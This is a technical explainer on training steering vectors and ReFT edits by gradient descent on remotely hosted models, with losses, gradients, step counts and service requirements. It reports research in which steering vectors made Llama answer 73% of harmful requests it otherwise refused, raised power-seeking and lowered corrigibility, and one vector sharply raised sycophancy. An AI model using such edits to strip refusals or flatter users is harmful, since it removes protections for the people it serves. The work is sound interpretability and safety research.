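# Training steering vectors and low-rank representation edits on a remotely hosted model

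## Steering vectors, gradients and remote models: the background

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change its behavior. Different vectors can make a chat model refuse more requests or keep returning to a chosen subject. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. Some researchers replace the fixed vector with a small trained function, such as a low-rank edit, which changes the internal state only along a few directions.

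Researchers can obtain a steering vector by recording a model's internal states on contrasting texts and averaging the differences, or by gradient descent. Gradient descent starts from some vector, calculates how a small change in it would alter a loss (a number that measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour), moves the vector slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Each repetition requires information from inside the network, which is much harder to get when the model runs on somebody else's machine than on the researcher's own.

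### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Its length d is the model's hidden size: 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model, 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B. Every layer reads the stream and adds two things back to it: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each position alone. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the stream after layer L as a sum:

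h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, and a(k) and m(k) are the attention and MLP outputs of layer k. After the last layer the model rescales the stream to a vector z and takes the dot product of z with a vector u(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. These scores, the logits, determine the probability of each possible next token. The log-probability, or logprob, of token y is

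log P(y) = z · u(y) − C

where C is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, and so is the same for every y.

Adding a steering vector v at layer L means replacing the stream h at that layer with h + v, at some or all token positions. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, note that researchers often steer all the generated tokens. Engineers call the layer, module and set of positions where an edit is made a hook point. The layers above L compute their outputs from the shifted stream, and attention carries the shift at one position to later positions. On a fixed text, the computation below the hook point does not change.

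### Averaged vectors and trained vectors

The averaging method goes by the names contrastive activation addition and difference-in-means. It starts from N pairs of texts, one text in each pair showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite. In one common design both texts contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the stream at layer L, and computes

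v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

over the pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this is the same as the difference between the mean of the positive activations and the mean of the negative ones, and that the favourable case is the one where the two sets form distinct clusters. The whole procedure takes 2N forward passes (ordinary runs of the model from input to output) and no gradients, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) accordingly calls it "optimization-free".

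Im and Li prove that the mean difference minimises the expected squared distance between h⁺ and h⁻ + v, so in that sense it is the best possible vector. The proof is that the derivative of that distance with respect to v is zero exactly when v equals the mean difference. In their experiments on Llama-7B-Chat, with every vector added at layer 13, the mean difference also did better than the alternatives on most behaviours. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, it reached 90% accuracy, against 80% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 64% for one taken from the main direction of variation among the differences.

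But the theorem concerns distances between activations at layer L, and researchers usually care about what the model writes. A loss on the output depends on v through the nonlinear layers above L, so no formula gives the best v directly, and researchers usually find it by gradient descent. Im and Li's comparison did not include a vector trained this way, so the average's good results there do not show which approach works better.

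Im and Li also trained their classifier by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, but they used activations they had already recorded, so no gradient passed through the language model. That method, like averaging, needs only a service that returns activations. The vectors discussed below are trained with a loss computed from the model's output.

### The gradient of an added vector

Take one text, and let S be the set of positions at which v goes in. Write hₜ for the stream at layer L and position t before the addition, so that the layers above read h′ₜ = hₜ + v wherever t is in S. Now change v by a tiny vector δ. Every h′ₜ in S moves by exactly δ, because hₜ comes from below and does not depend on v. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to h′ₜ: a vector of d slopes, one for each coordinate of the stream at that position. To first order, the loss changes by the sum of gₜ · δ over the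 positions in S. Therefore

∂loss/∂v = Σ gₜ, summed over all t in S.

The gradient for the vector v is the sum of the gradients gₜ at the hidden states to which v is added. Each gₜ already includes the influence of position t on later tokens through attention, so the formula needs no extra term for it. If the researcher scales v by a strength α before adding it, the sum is multiplied by α. The sum also runs over all texts in a batch and all layers where the same v is added. A fixed vector is limited because the gradients from two positions that need opposite changes cancel, so training does not adjust v for either position.

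Computing gₜ takes a backward pass, which begins at the output. For the loss −log P(y) at a single position, the logprob formula above gives the gradient with respect to z as

Σ P(s) u(s) − u(y)

with the sum over every token s in the vocabulary. This is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's own probabilities, minus the vector of the right token. From there the computation goes down through the network. At each layer it turns the gradient at the layer's output into the gradient at the layer's input, an operation called a vector-Jacobian product (the Jacobian being the matrix of slopes of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs). It can stop at layer L, since v affects nothing lower down. In a 32-layer model with v added after layer 13, the backward pass crosses 19 layers.

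Training a steering vector takes less computation in the backward pass than ordinary training because the model's weights are frozen. For a weight matrix W with input x, output Wx and gradient g at the output, ordinary training computes two products. The first is Wᵀg, the gradient at the input, which is passed back to earlier parts of the model. The second is gxᵀ, the gradient for W, which is used only to update W. Steering vector training can skip the second product for every weight matrix, which removes about half the arithmetic of the matrix multiplications in the backward pass, along with the memory for weight gradients as large as the model.

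Changing each coordinate of v in turn and rerunning the model gives the gradient without a backward pass. One gradient would require 768 additional forward passes in the smallest GPT-2 model and 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B.

### One optimizer step

To compute the loss, the researcher uses teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a prompt together with the desired response and reading the logprob of the actual next token at each position. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logprobs. Because the text is known beforehand, a single forward pass covers all positions. If the model generated its own response, it would pick tokens one at a time, and ordinary gradients do not pass through those choices.

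*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes an early and very simple way to train steering vectors with gradients. The method finds a separate vector for each sentence by maximising the summed logprobs of the sentence's tokens while GPT-2 stays frozen. Each step runs a forward pass with the current vector added, runs a backward pass to the point of addition, sums the gradient over positions, and updates the vector.

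The update there uses Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014 and that remains, with its variants, the usual choice. Adam does not simply subtract the gradient g. It keeps two running averages for every trained number, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

v ← v − η m / (√s + ε)

The first average smooths out noise between batches. Dividing by the square root of the second evens out the step size across coordinates. The constants β₁ and β₂ are typically 0.9 and 0.999, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and η is the learning rate. Both averages start at zero, so Adam rescales them in the early steps to compensate. Together m and s form the optimizer state, which is only 2d numbers for a steering vector. These numbers must be kept from one step to the next, and the machine that applies the update must have access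 to them.

Since the division removes most of the gradient's scale, η roughly decides how far each coordinate moves per step, and a sensible value depends on the size of the model's activations. *SALSA* (2026), which works with models that take speech as input, trains its vectors with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on one example at a time, with a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.0005. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), on speech recognition, starts every vector at zero and trains the vectors for all layers at once. Its learning rates range from 0.001 for wav2vec 2.0 to 0.05 for HuBERT, whose activations are larger. It trains for 500 steps, which was more than enough, probably because there are so few numbers to learn. Because these are speech models, that step count is a rough guide at best for large language models.

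LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also leaves the original weights frozen. It adds two thin trainable matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W, so that the layer outputs Wx + BAx instead of Wx. The inner dimension r of the product BA is small. With r = 8, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The term BAx varies with the input x, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input. Training with LoRA also requires the backward pass to compute gradients for B and A at every matrix that has an adapter. Commercial training services such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker offer LoRA rather than steering vectors.

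### Who needs a remote model

Many researchers cannot run the models they would like to study. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) report in *NNsight and NDIF* that loading a model with 530 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. They put the practical limit for laboratories with high-end GPUs at around 70 billion parameters. Researchers studying larger models have to split them across several machines and adapt their experiments to the split. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which stronger open models were by then scoring above 70%. In response, they introduced NDIF, a shared service that hosts open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) and runs experiments written with their library,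 NNsight.

Researchers who want to study closed models cannot solve their access problem by renting more hardware, because the developer keeps the weights private. They can instead study an open model as a substitute. *Sightline* (2026), a system for tracing which parts of an input shaped an output, runs an open model over the closed model's recorded prompt and response (teacher forcing) and reads the open model's attention. Chlenski and colleagues tested how far such substitutes can be trusted, using eleven models and a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Across pairs of models, the median r² (the share of variation in one model's values that the other's account for) was 0.72 for confidence in the answer, but only 0.45 for how much that confidence shifted when a sentence was removed from the prompt. Models often gave the same answer but relied on different sentences to reach it. Steering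 faces a more basic obstacle, because a vector trained on the substitute belongs to the substitute's own hidden space, and an ordinary text API provides no way to insert it into the closed model.

### Gradient access to closed models in late 2026

Searches up to November 2026 found no closed frontier developer that publicly offers gradients with respect to activations. The searches covered research papers, policy documents and press reports but not the developers' API documentation, so they could have missed one. If there is none, a member of the public who wants to train a steering vector by gradient descent on a remote model has to use an open-weight model that someone else hosts.

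*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no known closed model provides its internal states, and that none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 gives the probability of a token the user chooses. Chlenski and colleagues could get logprobs for the few most likely tokens from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini models they tested, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models expose no logprobs. A few logprobs are not enough for the backward pass, because even its first quantity, the gradient at z, requires the probabilities and vectors of the whole vocabulary.

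Two public or semi-public offers came somewhat closer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that OpenAI had a public API for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Such a service uses gradients on the model developer's side without giving them to the user. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* describes a test in which Anthropic let selected developers strengthen concepts inside Claude. In the sign-up form, Anthropic promised access to a subset of Claude's existing features and warned that it might discontinue the service at any time. Neither account mentions gradients.

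Outside safety evaluators have asked for more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places gradients in the highest level of access, "white-box", above a "grey-box" level that allows limited views of activations and some fine-tuning. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluators have neither level and work only with inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators should receive intermediate activations, and should be able to use steering wherever a developer steers its own models in safety tests. It notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lists gradients as part of adequate access for evaluators inside the company.

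On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models in a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes model checkpoints, source code and training data. The list does not include gradients, but anyone with a checkpoint, the code and the hardware to run the model can compute them, so some assessors may be able to train steering vectors on a closed frontier model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says it will have "deep access" to internal models, a phrase that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises as undefined.

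## Steering vectors trained on preferences and examples

A researcher who trains a steering vector through a model's output must first choose a loss, which determines what data to collect, how often the model runs in each step, and what a remote service has to support. The simplest loss falls as the model gives more probability to example responses. Preference losses instead compare two responses to the same question, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which most later studies of preference-trained vectors adopt or try to improve on.

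BiPO was developed to address a fault in steering vectors made by averaging activations over multiple-choice questions. Averaging assumes that the activation at an answer letter represents the behaviour the letter stands for. Cao and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a question about buried gold worth billions, appended the letter for secretly keeping it, and added the averaged "wealth-seeking" vector. The model's continuation advised against keeping the gold. In their data on harmful requests, the continuation contradicted the appended answer in every training example. Because the activation at the letter was a poor guide to what the model would go on to write, they trained on the probability of whole responses instead.

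### The BiPO loss

The training data are triples: an open question q without answer options, a complete response r_T that shows the target behaviour, and a complete response r_O that shows the opposite. Write ℓ(r; u) for the log-probability of response r to question q when the vector u goes into the residual stream at layer L, read off by teacher forcing. With no vector added, it becomes ℓ(r; 0). For one triple, the loss is

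M = dβ { [ℓ(r_T; dv) − ℓ(r_T; 0)] − [ℓ(r_O; dv) − ℓ(r_O; 0)] }

loss = −log σ(M), where σ(M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−M)).

The first square bracket is the amount by which steering raises the log-probability of the target response, and the second is the corresponding amount for the opposite response. Their difference is positive when steering favours the target response, and the logistic function σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how large the difference must be to bring that number close to 1.

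Here d is a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, not the hidden size. Randomizing the sign trains the same vector to steer in both directions. When d is +1, the model runs with v added, and the loss falls as the target response becomes more likely relative to the opposite one. When d is −1, the model runs with v subtracted, and the loss falls as the target response becomes relatively less likely.

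The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for fine-tuning a model's weights on preferred and rejected responses. DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen reference copy. In BiPO the reference is the same model without the vector, so one copy of the weights is enough.

Suppose the unsteered log-probabilities are −60 for the target response and −40 for the opposite one, and adding v changes them to −50 and −45. The target gains 10 and the opposite loses 5, so M = 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. Before training, v is zero, so M is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair.

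Training starts from v = 0. At each step, the researcher draws a batch of pairs and one sign d for the whole batch, computes the steered log-probabilities of both responses in every pair, averages the loss, runs the backward pass down to layer L, and updates v with AdamW. Cao and colleagues used batches of four pairs and a learning rate that rose to 0.0005 over the first 100 steps, then fell along a cosine curve. A weight decay of 0.05 also pulled v slightly towards zero at each step.

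### The gradient and the cost of one step

The sign d appears twice in the loss, in front of the braces and again inside dv. When the researcher differentiates, the two factors multiply to d² = 1, and what remains is

∂loss/∂v = −β σ(−M) [G_T − G_O]

G_T is the gradient of the target response's log-probability with respect to the hidden states that receive the vector, summed over those positions. G_O is the same sum for the opposite response. Both signs of d push v in the direction that favours the target response, but the gradients are evaluated at h + v when d = +1 and at h − v when d = −1. On the first step v is zero, so the two signs give the same update. Later the updates differ because the layers above L are nonlinear, and a vector trained only with d = +1 could work when added but have an unrelated effect when subtracted.

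The factor σ(−M) weights each pair. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the pair's gap widens, and is 0.18 in the example above. Pairs that the vector already separates well therefore contribute little.

Computed as written, the formula requires four forward passes per pair, because each of the two responses runs once with the vector and once without it. Only the two passes with the vector need a backward pass. A batch of four pairs therefore takes 16 forward and 8 backward passes, although a GPU with enough memory can process many of them together.

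The unsteered values ℓ(r_T; 0) and ℓ(r_O; 0) don't depend on v or d, so the researcher can compute them once and store them. Cao and colleagues' power-seeking data contain 642 pairs, which require 1,284 unsteered passes and produce one stored number per pass. Recomputing the values in each of 20 epochs (full runs through the data) would take 25,680 passes. With v at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, the backward pass covers only about half the layers, and storing the values reduces the total computation per step by roughly 40%. The researcher could also store the residual streams at layer 15, which don't change either, but that takes 4,096 numbers per token.

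### Results with BiPO

Cao and colleagues trained steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on a single A100 GPU. GPT-4 graded the steered models' answers to open questions from 1 to 4. On power-seeking, Llama scored 1.67 without a vector, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. The hallucination vector raised the score from 1.37 to 2.64. The vector for "corrigible-less-HHH" (accepting changes that make the model less helpful, harmless and honest) had a much weaker effect, raising the score only from 1.50 to 1.62.

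The BiPO vector differed most clearly from averaged vectors on harmful requests. Llama answered none of them without steering or with either of two averaged vectors, but answered 73% with the BiPO vector. Subtracting the BiPO vector reduced the success rate of a known attack, which appends a string of optimised characters to the request, from 16% to 0%. Accuracy on MMLU stayed between 45.4% and 46.0% with the persona vectors, compared with 45.9% for the unsteered model.

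Im and Li's comparison, in which averaged vectors did best, left out vectors trained through the output. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the omission mattered, because both of their averaged baselines did worse than BiPO. One was at a disadvantage because it was built from multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, but the other was built from free-form responses.

They also trained vectors at several layers of Llama. Vectors at layer 15 had the strongest effect, and earlier researchers had found the same layer best for averaged vectors. If the two methods also agree on other models, a researcher can use averages, which need only forward passes, to find the best layer and then train a single vector there by gradient descent. The vectors also worked on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2, so a researcher whose own model is a fine-tuned version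 of a hosted one may be able to train a vector on the hosted model and use it on their own.

### Cross-entropy on examples

A researcher who has only positive examples can minimise −ℓ(r_T; v), the cross-entropy of the target response. The 2022 work on GPT-2 used this loss to train a separate vector for each sentence, whereas here many examples share one vector. Each example takes one forward and one backward pass, with no unsteered run. The training set can be as small as one example. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* cites 2025 work by Dunefsky and Cohan that optimised vectors for safety-relevant behaviour this way.

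With this loss, how well a vector works depends heavily on the strength at which it is applied during training. The AxBench benchmark tests whether a vector makes the model bring a given concept into its answers. GPT-4o mini grades each answer for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score runs from 0 to 2. Vectors trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.072 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and 0.024 on the 9-billion-parameter version. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead drew a random strength α at every step, from a set that ran from 2 to 20 for both models, and the resulting vectors scored 0.663 and 0.788.

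Adam may explain part of the gap, because its step size for v hardly depends on the gradient's scale. With α = 10, the shift αv that the model receives grows ten times as fast as with α = 1, and training on AxBench lasts at most a few hundred steps. But the scores at strength 1 come from an earlier set of experiments, so other settings may also have contributed.

### RePS and the objections to BiPO

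Wu and colleagues make two criticisms of BiPO. The first is that the unsteered terms in the loss keep the steered model close to the original, when researchers often want behaviour that the original finds very unlikely, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. In the worked example above, the target response is still less likely than its opposite after steering (−50 against −45), yet the pair's weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, because the loss measures how much the gap has narrowed from its original 20. Without the unsteered terms, M would be −0.5 and the weight 0.62, so the pair would contribute more to training.

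They also criticize BiPO for treating suppression of a concept as the exact reverse of promoting it. This is plausible for a trait such as power-seeking, since a model can seek power or shun it. It is less clear what the reverse of mentioning a bridge would be, since a model that doesn't mention the bridge gives an ordinary answer.

Their alternative is reference-free preference steering (RePS). Here r_T is a response that includes the concept, r_O is an ordinary response to the same instruction, and n_T and n_O are their lengths in tokens. The loss has two parts:

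Δ⁺ = (b⁺/n_T) ℓ(r_T; αv) − (1/n_O) ℓ(r_O; αv)

Δ⁻ = (b⁻/n_O) ℓ_null(r_O) − (1/n_T) ℓ_null(r_T)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Δ⁺ covers promotion, with v added at a random positive strength α. Δ⁻ covers suppression, and ℓ_null is the log-probability when the model runs with the concept's direction removed instead of reversed. At each position, the edit replaces the stream h with

h − max(h · v, 0) v / ‖v‖²

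This deletes whatever part of h points along v, and leaves h alone if that part is negative.

The weight b⁺ is ℓ(r_O; 0) − ℓ(r_T; 0), or 1 if that difference is smaller than 1. In the worked example it would be 20, so RePS would put twenty times the weight on the unlikely response. The weight b⁻ is the same quantity with the responses exchanged. The method therefore needs the unsteered log-probabilities of both responses, despite the name "reference-free", and the researcher can store them as in BiPO. The optimisation takes more compute because the model runs both responses under both edits, which requires four forward and four backward passes per pair.

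Wu and colleagues tested RePS on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using 72 training pairs for each concept. They report that it consistently steered better than cross-entropy and BiPO. For suppressing concepts, it matched cross-entropy on the Gemma-2 models and did better on the larger Gemma-3 models. Suppression with the vectors also held up against prompts that got the model to ignore a written instruction to avoid the concept.

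These results support the criticism for content concepts. They do not settle whether BiPO is worse for character traits, where the target responses are closer to the model's usual output and the opposite behaviour is well defined.

### Training the strength and steering only the prompt

If a vector is trained at random strengths, the researcher still has to choose a strength at which to use it. The usual procedure is to generate answers at each of 14 strengths and have a language model grade them, repeating this for every vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* avoids this search by training the strength α together with the vector v. Let G be the sum of the loss gradients at the hidden states to which the vector is added. Then the gradient for v is αG and the gradient for α is the dot product G · v, so training α requires nothing further from the model.

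The two parameters need different learning rates. In one step the shift αv changes by

Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

and the paper requires that none of these terms vanish or explode as the model's hidden size grows. It follows that the product of the two learning rates should stay constant across hidden sizes. The paper makes v's rate fall with the square root of the hidden size and α's rate rise with it. Constants remain, and it finds them by a search on three concepts. The search grid contains 192 combinations of settings for each Gemma model and loss, or 576 training runs if a researcher tried them all. The results carry over to other vectors at the same layer, and the paper estimates that the additional tuning pays for itself after about 55 vectors.

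The paper's other change is to add the vector only at a few prompt tokens. Conventional steering also adds it at every token the model generates. A prompt-only vector alters the keys and values that the attention layers compute for those few positions, which the model continues to attend to as it generates text. In tests with ten concepts per model, steering the first two and last two prompt tokens worked best. On Qwen2.5-32B, this scored 1.16, compared with 0.93 for steering all positions. Steering the whole prompt brought in the concept most strongly but reduced the overall score to 0.88.

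The main comparison uses 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. The two rows that begin with "Preference loss" use only the promotion half of RePS as the loss.

| How the vector was made | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activations | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Cross-entropy, random strength, all positions | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| RePS, random strength, all positions | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
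| Cross-entropy, trained strength, four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Preference loss, trained strength, all positions | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preference loss, trained strength, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| *No vector: a written instruction in the prompt* | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

Every trained vector in the table scores more than twice as high as the average on the same model. The gaps among the trained vectors are smaller, and some are within the noise. In the paper, repeated RePS evaluations on Gemma-2 9B with different random splits of the test instructions gave scores between 0.831 and 0.906. That range covers the whole difference between the last three vectors in that model's column. The advantage of four prompt tokens on Qwen is more convincing, because it appears with both losses.

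The positions matter most for the model's other abilities. Qwen solved 97.0% of a small set of arithmetic word problems without steering. Its accuracy fell to 6.6% with cross-entropy vectors at all positions and to 78.2% with vectors on four prompt tokens. With a written instruction to include the concept, its accuracy was 93.4%. On long prompts of about 1,000 tokens in the same test, prompt-only vectors were worse than conventional vectors at getting both Gemma models to express the concept, but better on Qwen.

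### The 32-vector study

The largest use of BiPO described here was in an experiment on people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a personal relationship with its user. They chose this method because they could adjust the vector's strength like a dose. A multiplier of +1 makes the model warm and self-disclosing, −1 makes it cold and formal, and values in between give intermediate behaviour.

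Three language models wrote the training cases, and a fourth graded them and removed about a tenth. Many cases were multi-turn conversations. Kirk and colleagues split these at each assistant reply and continued from both the relationship-seeking and the relationship-avoiding version, so that the vector would work whatever the model had said before. This produced 15,896 training examples, about 25 times as many as Cao and colleagues had for power-seeking.

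They trained 32 vectors on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, with seven candidate layers in the 8B model and nine in the 70B, and evaluated them after 10, 15 and 20 epochs. Training ran on eight H200 GPUs with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a batch size of 32. If that batch size is the total across GPUs, one epoch takes 497 steps, and a full search over the 16 combinations of model and layer, each for 20 epochs, would take about 159,000 steps.

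Choosing a vector also required a lot of steered text. Kirk and colleagues first measured log-probabilities at multipliers between −20 and 20 and found that the model was stable from −2 to 2. GPT-4o then graded answers within that range, producing 1.2 million scores. They chose a vector at layer 31 of the 70B model, trained for 10 epochs, or about 4,970 steps.

Each unit of the multiplier raised the graded relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. Written instructions of matching intensity changed it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. When simulated users demanded a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points at multipliers of ±1.5, while the prompted models shifted by about 4. On most of twelve benchmarks, the steered model scored within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model for multipliers between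 −1 and 1.

The vector also changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. In the main trials, participants who talked to a relationship-seeking version reported 6 points more distress at parting from it, on a 100-point scale. Part of that effect could come from flattery instead of friendliness.

Wu and colleagues had doubted that BiPO works well on large models, citing another team's tests. Kirk and colleagues' vector shows that BiPO can work on a 70-billion-parameter model, given thousands of examples and a trait with a clear opposite. They did not train a RePS vector on the same data, so their study doesn't show whether RePS, the newer loss, would have done better.

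### Step counts

Based on the published settings, the estimated number of optimizer steps per vector is the number of examples divided by the batch size, rounded up, then multiplied by the number of epochs.

| Vector | Examples | Epochs | Batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO, power-seeking, Llama-2 7B | 642 | 20 | 4 | 3,220 |
| BiPO, hallucination, Llama-2 7B | 700 | 20 | 4 | 3,500 |
| BiPO, "corrigible-less-HHH", Llama-2 7B | 307 | 20 | 4 | 1,540 |
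| BiPO, power-seeking, Mistral 7B | 642 | 5 | 4 | 805 |
| BiPO, relationship-seeking, Llama 3.1 70B | 15,896 | 10 | 32 | 4,970 |
| Cross-entropy, one concept, Gemma-2 2B | 72 | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Preference loss, one concept, Gemma-2 2B | 72 | 12 | 6 | 144 |
| Preference loss, four prompt tokens, Gemma-2 9B | 72 | 24 | 6 | 288 |

Cao and colleagues' harmful-request vector probably took more training steps than any of these. They paired each of 320 requests with every refusal in a list. The printed list has seven refusals, which would give 2,240 pairs and 5,600 steps over 10 epochs.

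The range from 72 to several thousand steps mostly reflects dataset size and the number of epochs, not how many steps a vector needs. When Cao and colleagues varied the number of epochs, the effect levelled off with more training, so a shorter run might have been almost as good. The AxBench vectors are trained on few examples but with a learning rate of 0.04 or 0.08, about a hundred times BiPO's. For short runs on local hardware, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports about 1.5 minutes for a cross-entropy vector on Gemma-2 2B and up to 8 minutes for a preference-trained one.

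### What these losses require of a service

To support all these methods, a service must be able to add a vector of the model's hidden size at a layer the user chooses. It must also let the user set the positions separately for each text, since the positions of a prompt's last two tokens depend on its length. The sign d and the strength α need no special support, because the user can multiply the vector by both before sending it.

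The losses for promoting a behaviour depend on the model only through the total log-probability of each response, and the gradient for the added vector is always a weighted sum

Σ w(r) G(r)

over the responses r in the batch, where G(r) is the gradient of that response's log-probability at the edited hidden states, summed over positions. For cross-entropy, w is −1. For BiPO it is −βσ(−M) for the target response and +βσ(−M) for the opposite one, divided by the number of pairs in the batch. These weights depend on the steered log-probabilities, which exist only after the forward pass, so a service with a fixed cross-entropy loss cannot train a BiPO vector unless it also lets the user set new weights at every step.

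The suppression half of RePS removes an amount that depends on h · v at each position, so adding a vector isn't enough. The service must run a small function of the hidden state and differentiate through it. A user who only wants to promote a concept can leave out suppression, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* does.

Reinforcement learning uses the same weighted sum, but the model generates the training responses with the current vector applied. A grader assigns each response a reward, and in the basic method w(r) is minus the reward. The service must therefore generate steered text during training, either before each gradient step or every few steps. With fixed examples, the user needs steered generation only after training, to choose the strength and test the result.

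## Low-rank edits to hidden states: representation fine-tuning

A fixed steering vector shifts every hidden state in the same direction. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) replaces the vector with a small function that uses each hidden state h to compute the change applied to it, so the direction can differ between states. Gradient descent adjusts only the function's parameters.

*ReFT* (2024), which introduced the method, defines an intervention by its function, layer and token positions. A trained ReFT usually combines several interventions, and no two may edit the same position at the same layer. The main version is LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), and DiReFT is a simplified version that trains faster. The paper trains both with cross-entropy on example responses, but the preference losses described earlier would also work.

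### The LoReFT formula

LoReFT replaces the hidden state h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R and W are matrices with r rows and d columns, and b is a list of r numbers. The rank r is small, from 1 to 64 in the paper's searches. Each row of R is a direction in the hidden space, so Rh gives the coordinates of h along those r directions. Wh + b gives new values for those coordinates, computed from all of h. The bracket is the difference between the new and old values, and Rᵀ turns it back into a vector of length d.

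The rows of R are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others), so RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the edited state by R therefore gives Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b. The edit sets the r coordinates to Wh + b and does not change the part of h perpendicular to the rows of R.

The formula comes from interpretability research. To test whether a model stores a piece of information in a few directions, researchers run it on two inputs and overwrite the first input's coordinates Rh with the second input's coordinates Rs. If the output changes as predicted, they have evidence that those directions carry the information. LoReFT keeps the overwriting but learns the new values instead of copying them from another input.

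When W equals R, the terms Wh and Rh cancel, and the edit reduces to adding a steering vector, the constant Rᵀb. When W and b are both zero, the edit deletes the part of h that lies along the rows of R, much like the suppression half of RePS.

### An example with three dimensions

Take d = 3 and r = 1, with R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W = (0, 0, 2) and b = 1. The length of R is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

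Let the hidden state be h = (1, 3, 2). Its coordinate along R is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, and the target value for that coordinate is Wh + b = 4 + 1 = 5. The difference is 2, so the edit adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The edited state is (2.2, 4.6, 2), and its coordinate along R is 1.32 + 3.68 = 5, which matches the target.

Suppose only the last entry changes, so that h = (1, 3, −1). The old coordinate is still 3, but the new value is −2 + 1 = −1, so the edit adds −4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−2.4, −3.2, 0). The same trained function moves the two hidden states in opposite directions because their third entries differ.

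The example also shows why the length of R matters. If R were twice as long, (1.2, 1.6, 0), with W and b unchanged, the first hidden state's old coordinate would be 6 and the difference −1, so the edited state would be (−0.2, 1.4, 2). Its coordinate would be 2 instead of 5, because the correction is multiplied by the squared length of R, now 4.

### DiReFT

DiReFT replaces h with

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

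It does not subtract the old coordinates or require orthonormal rows. With W₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W₁ = (0, 0, 2) and b = 1, it would add five times the direction to the first hidden state above, raising its coordinate from 3 to 8. The formula is close to LoRA's BAx, except that it has a bias and acts on the residual stream instead of alongside a weight matrix.

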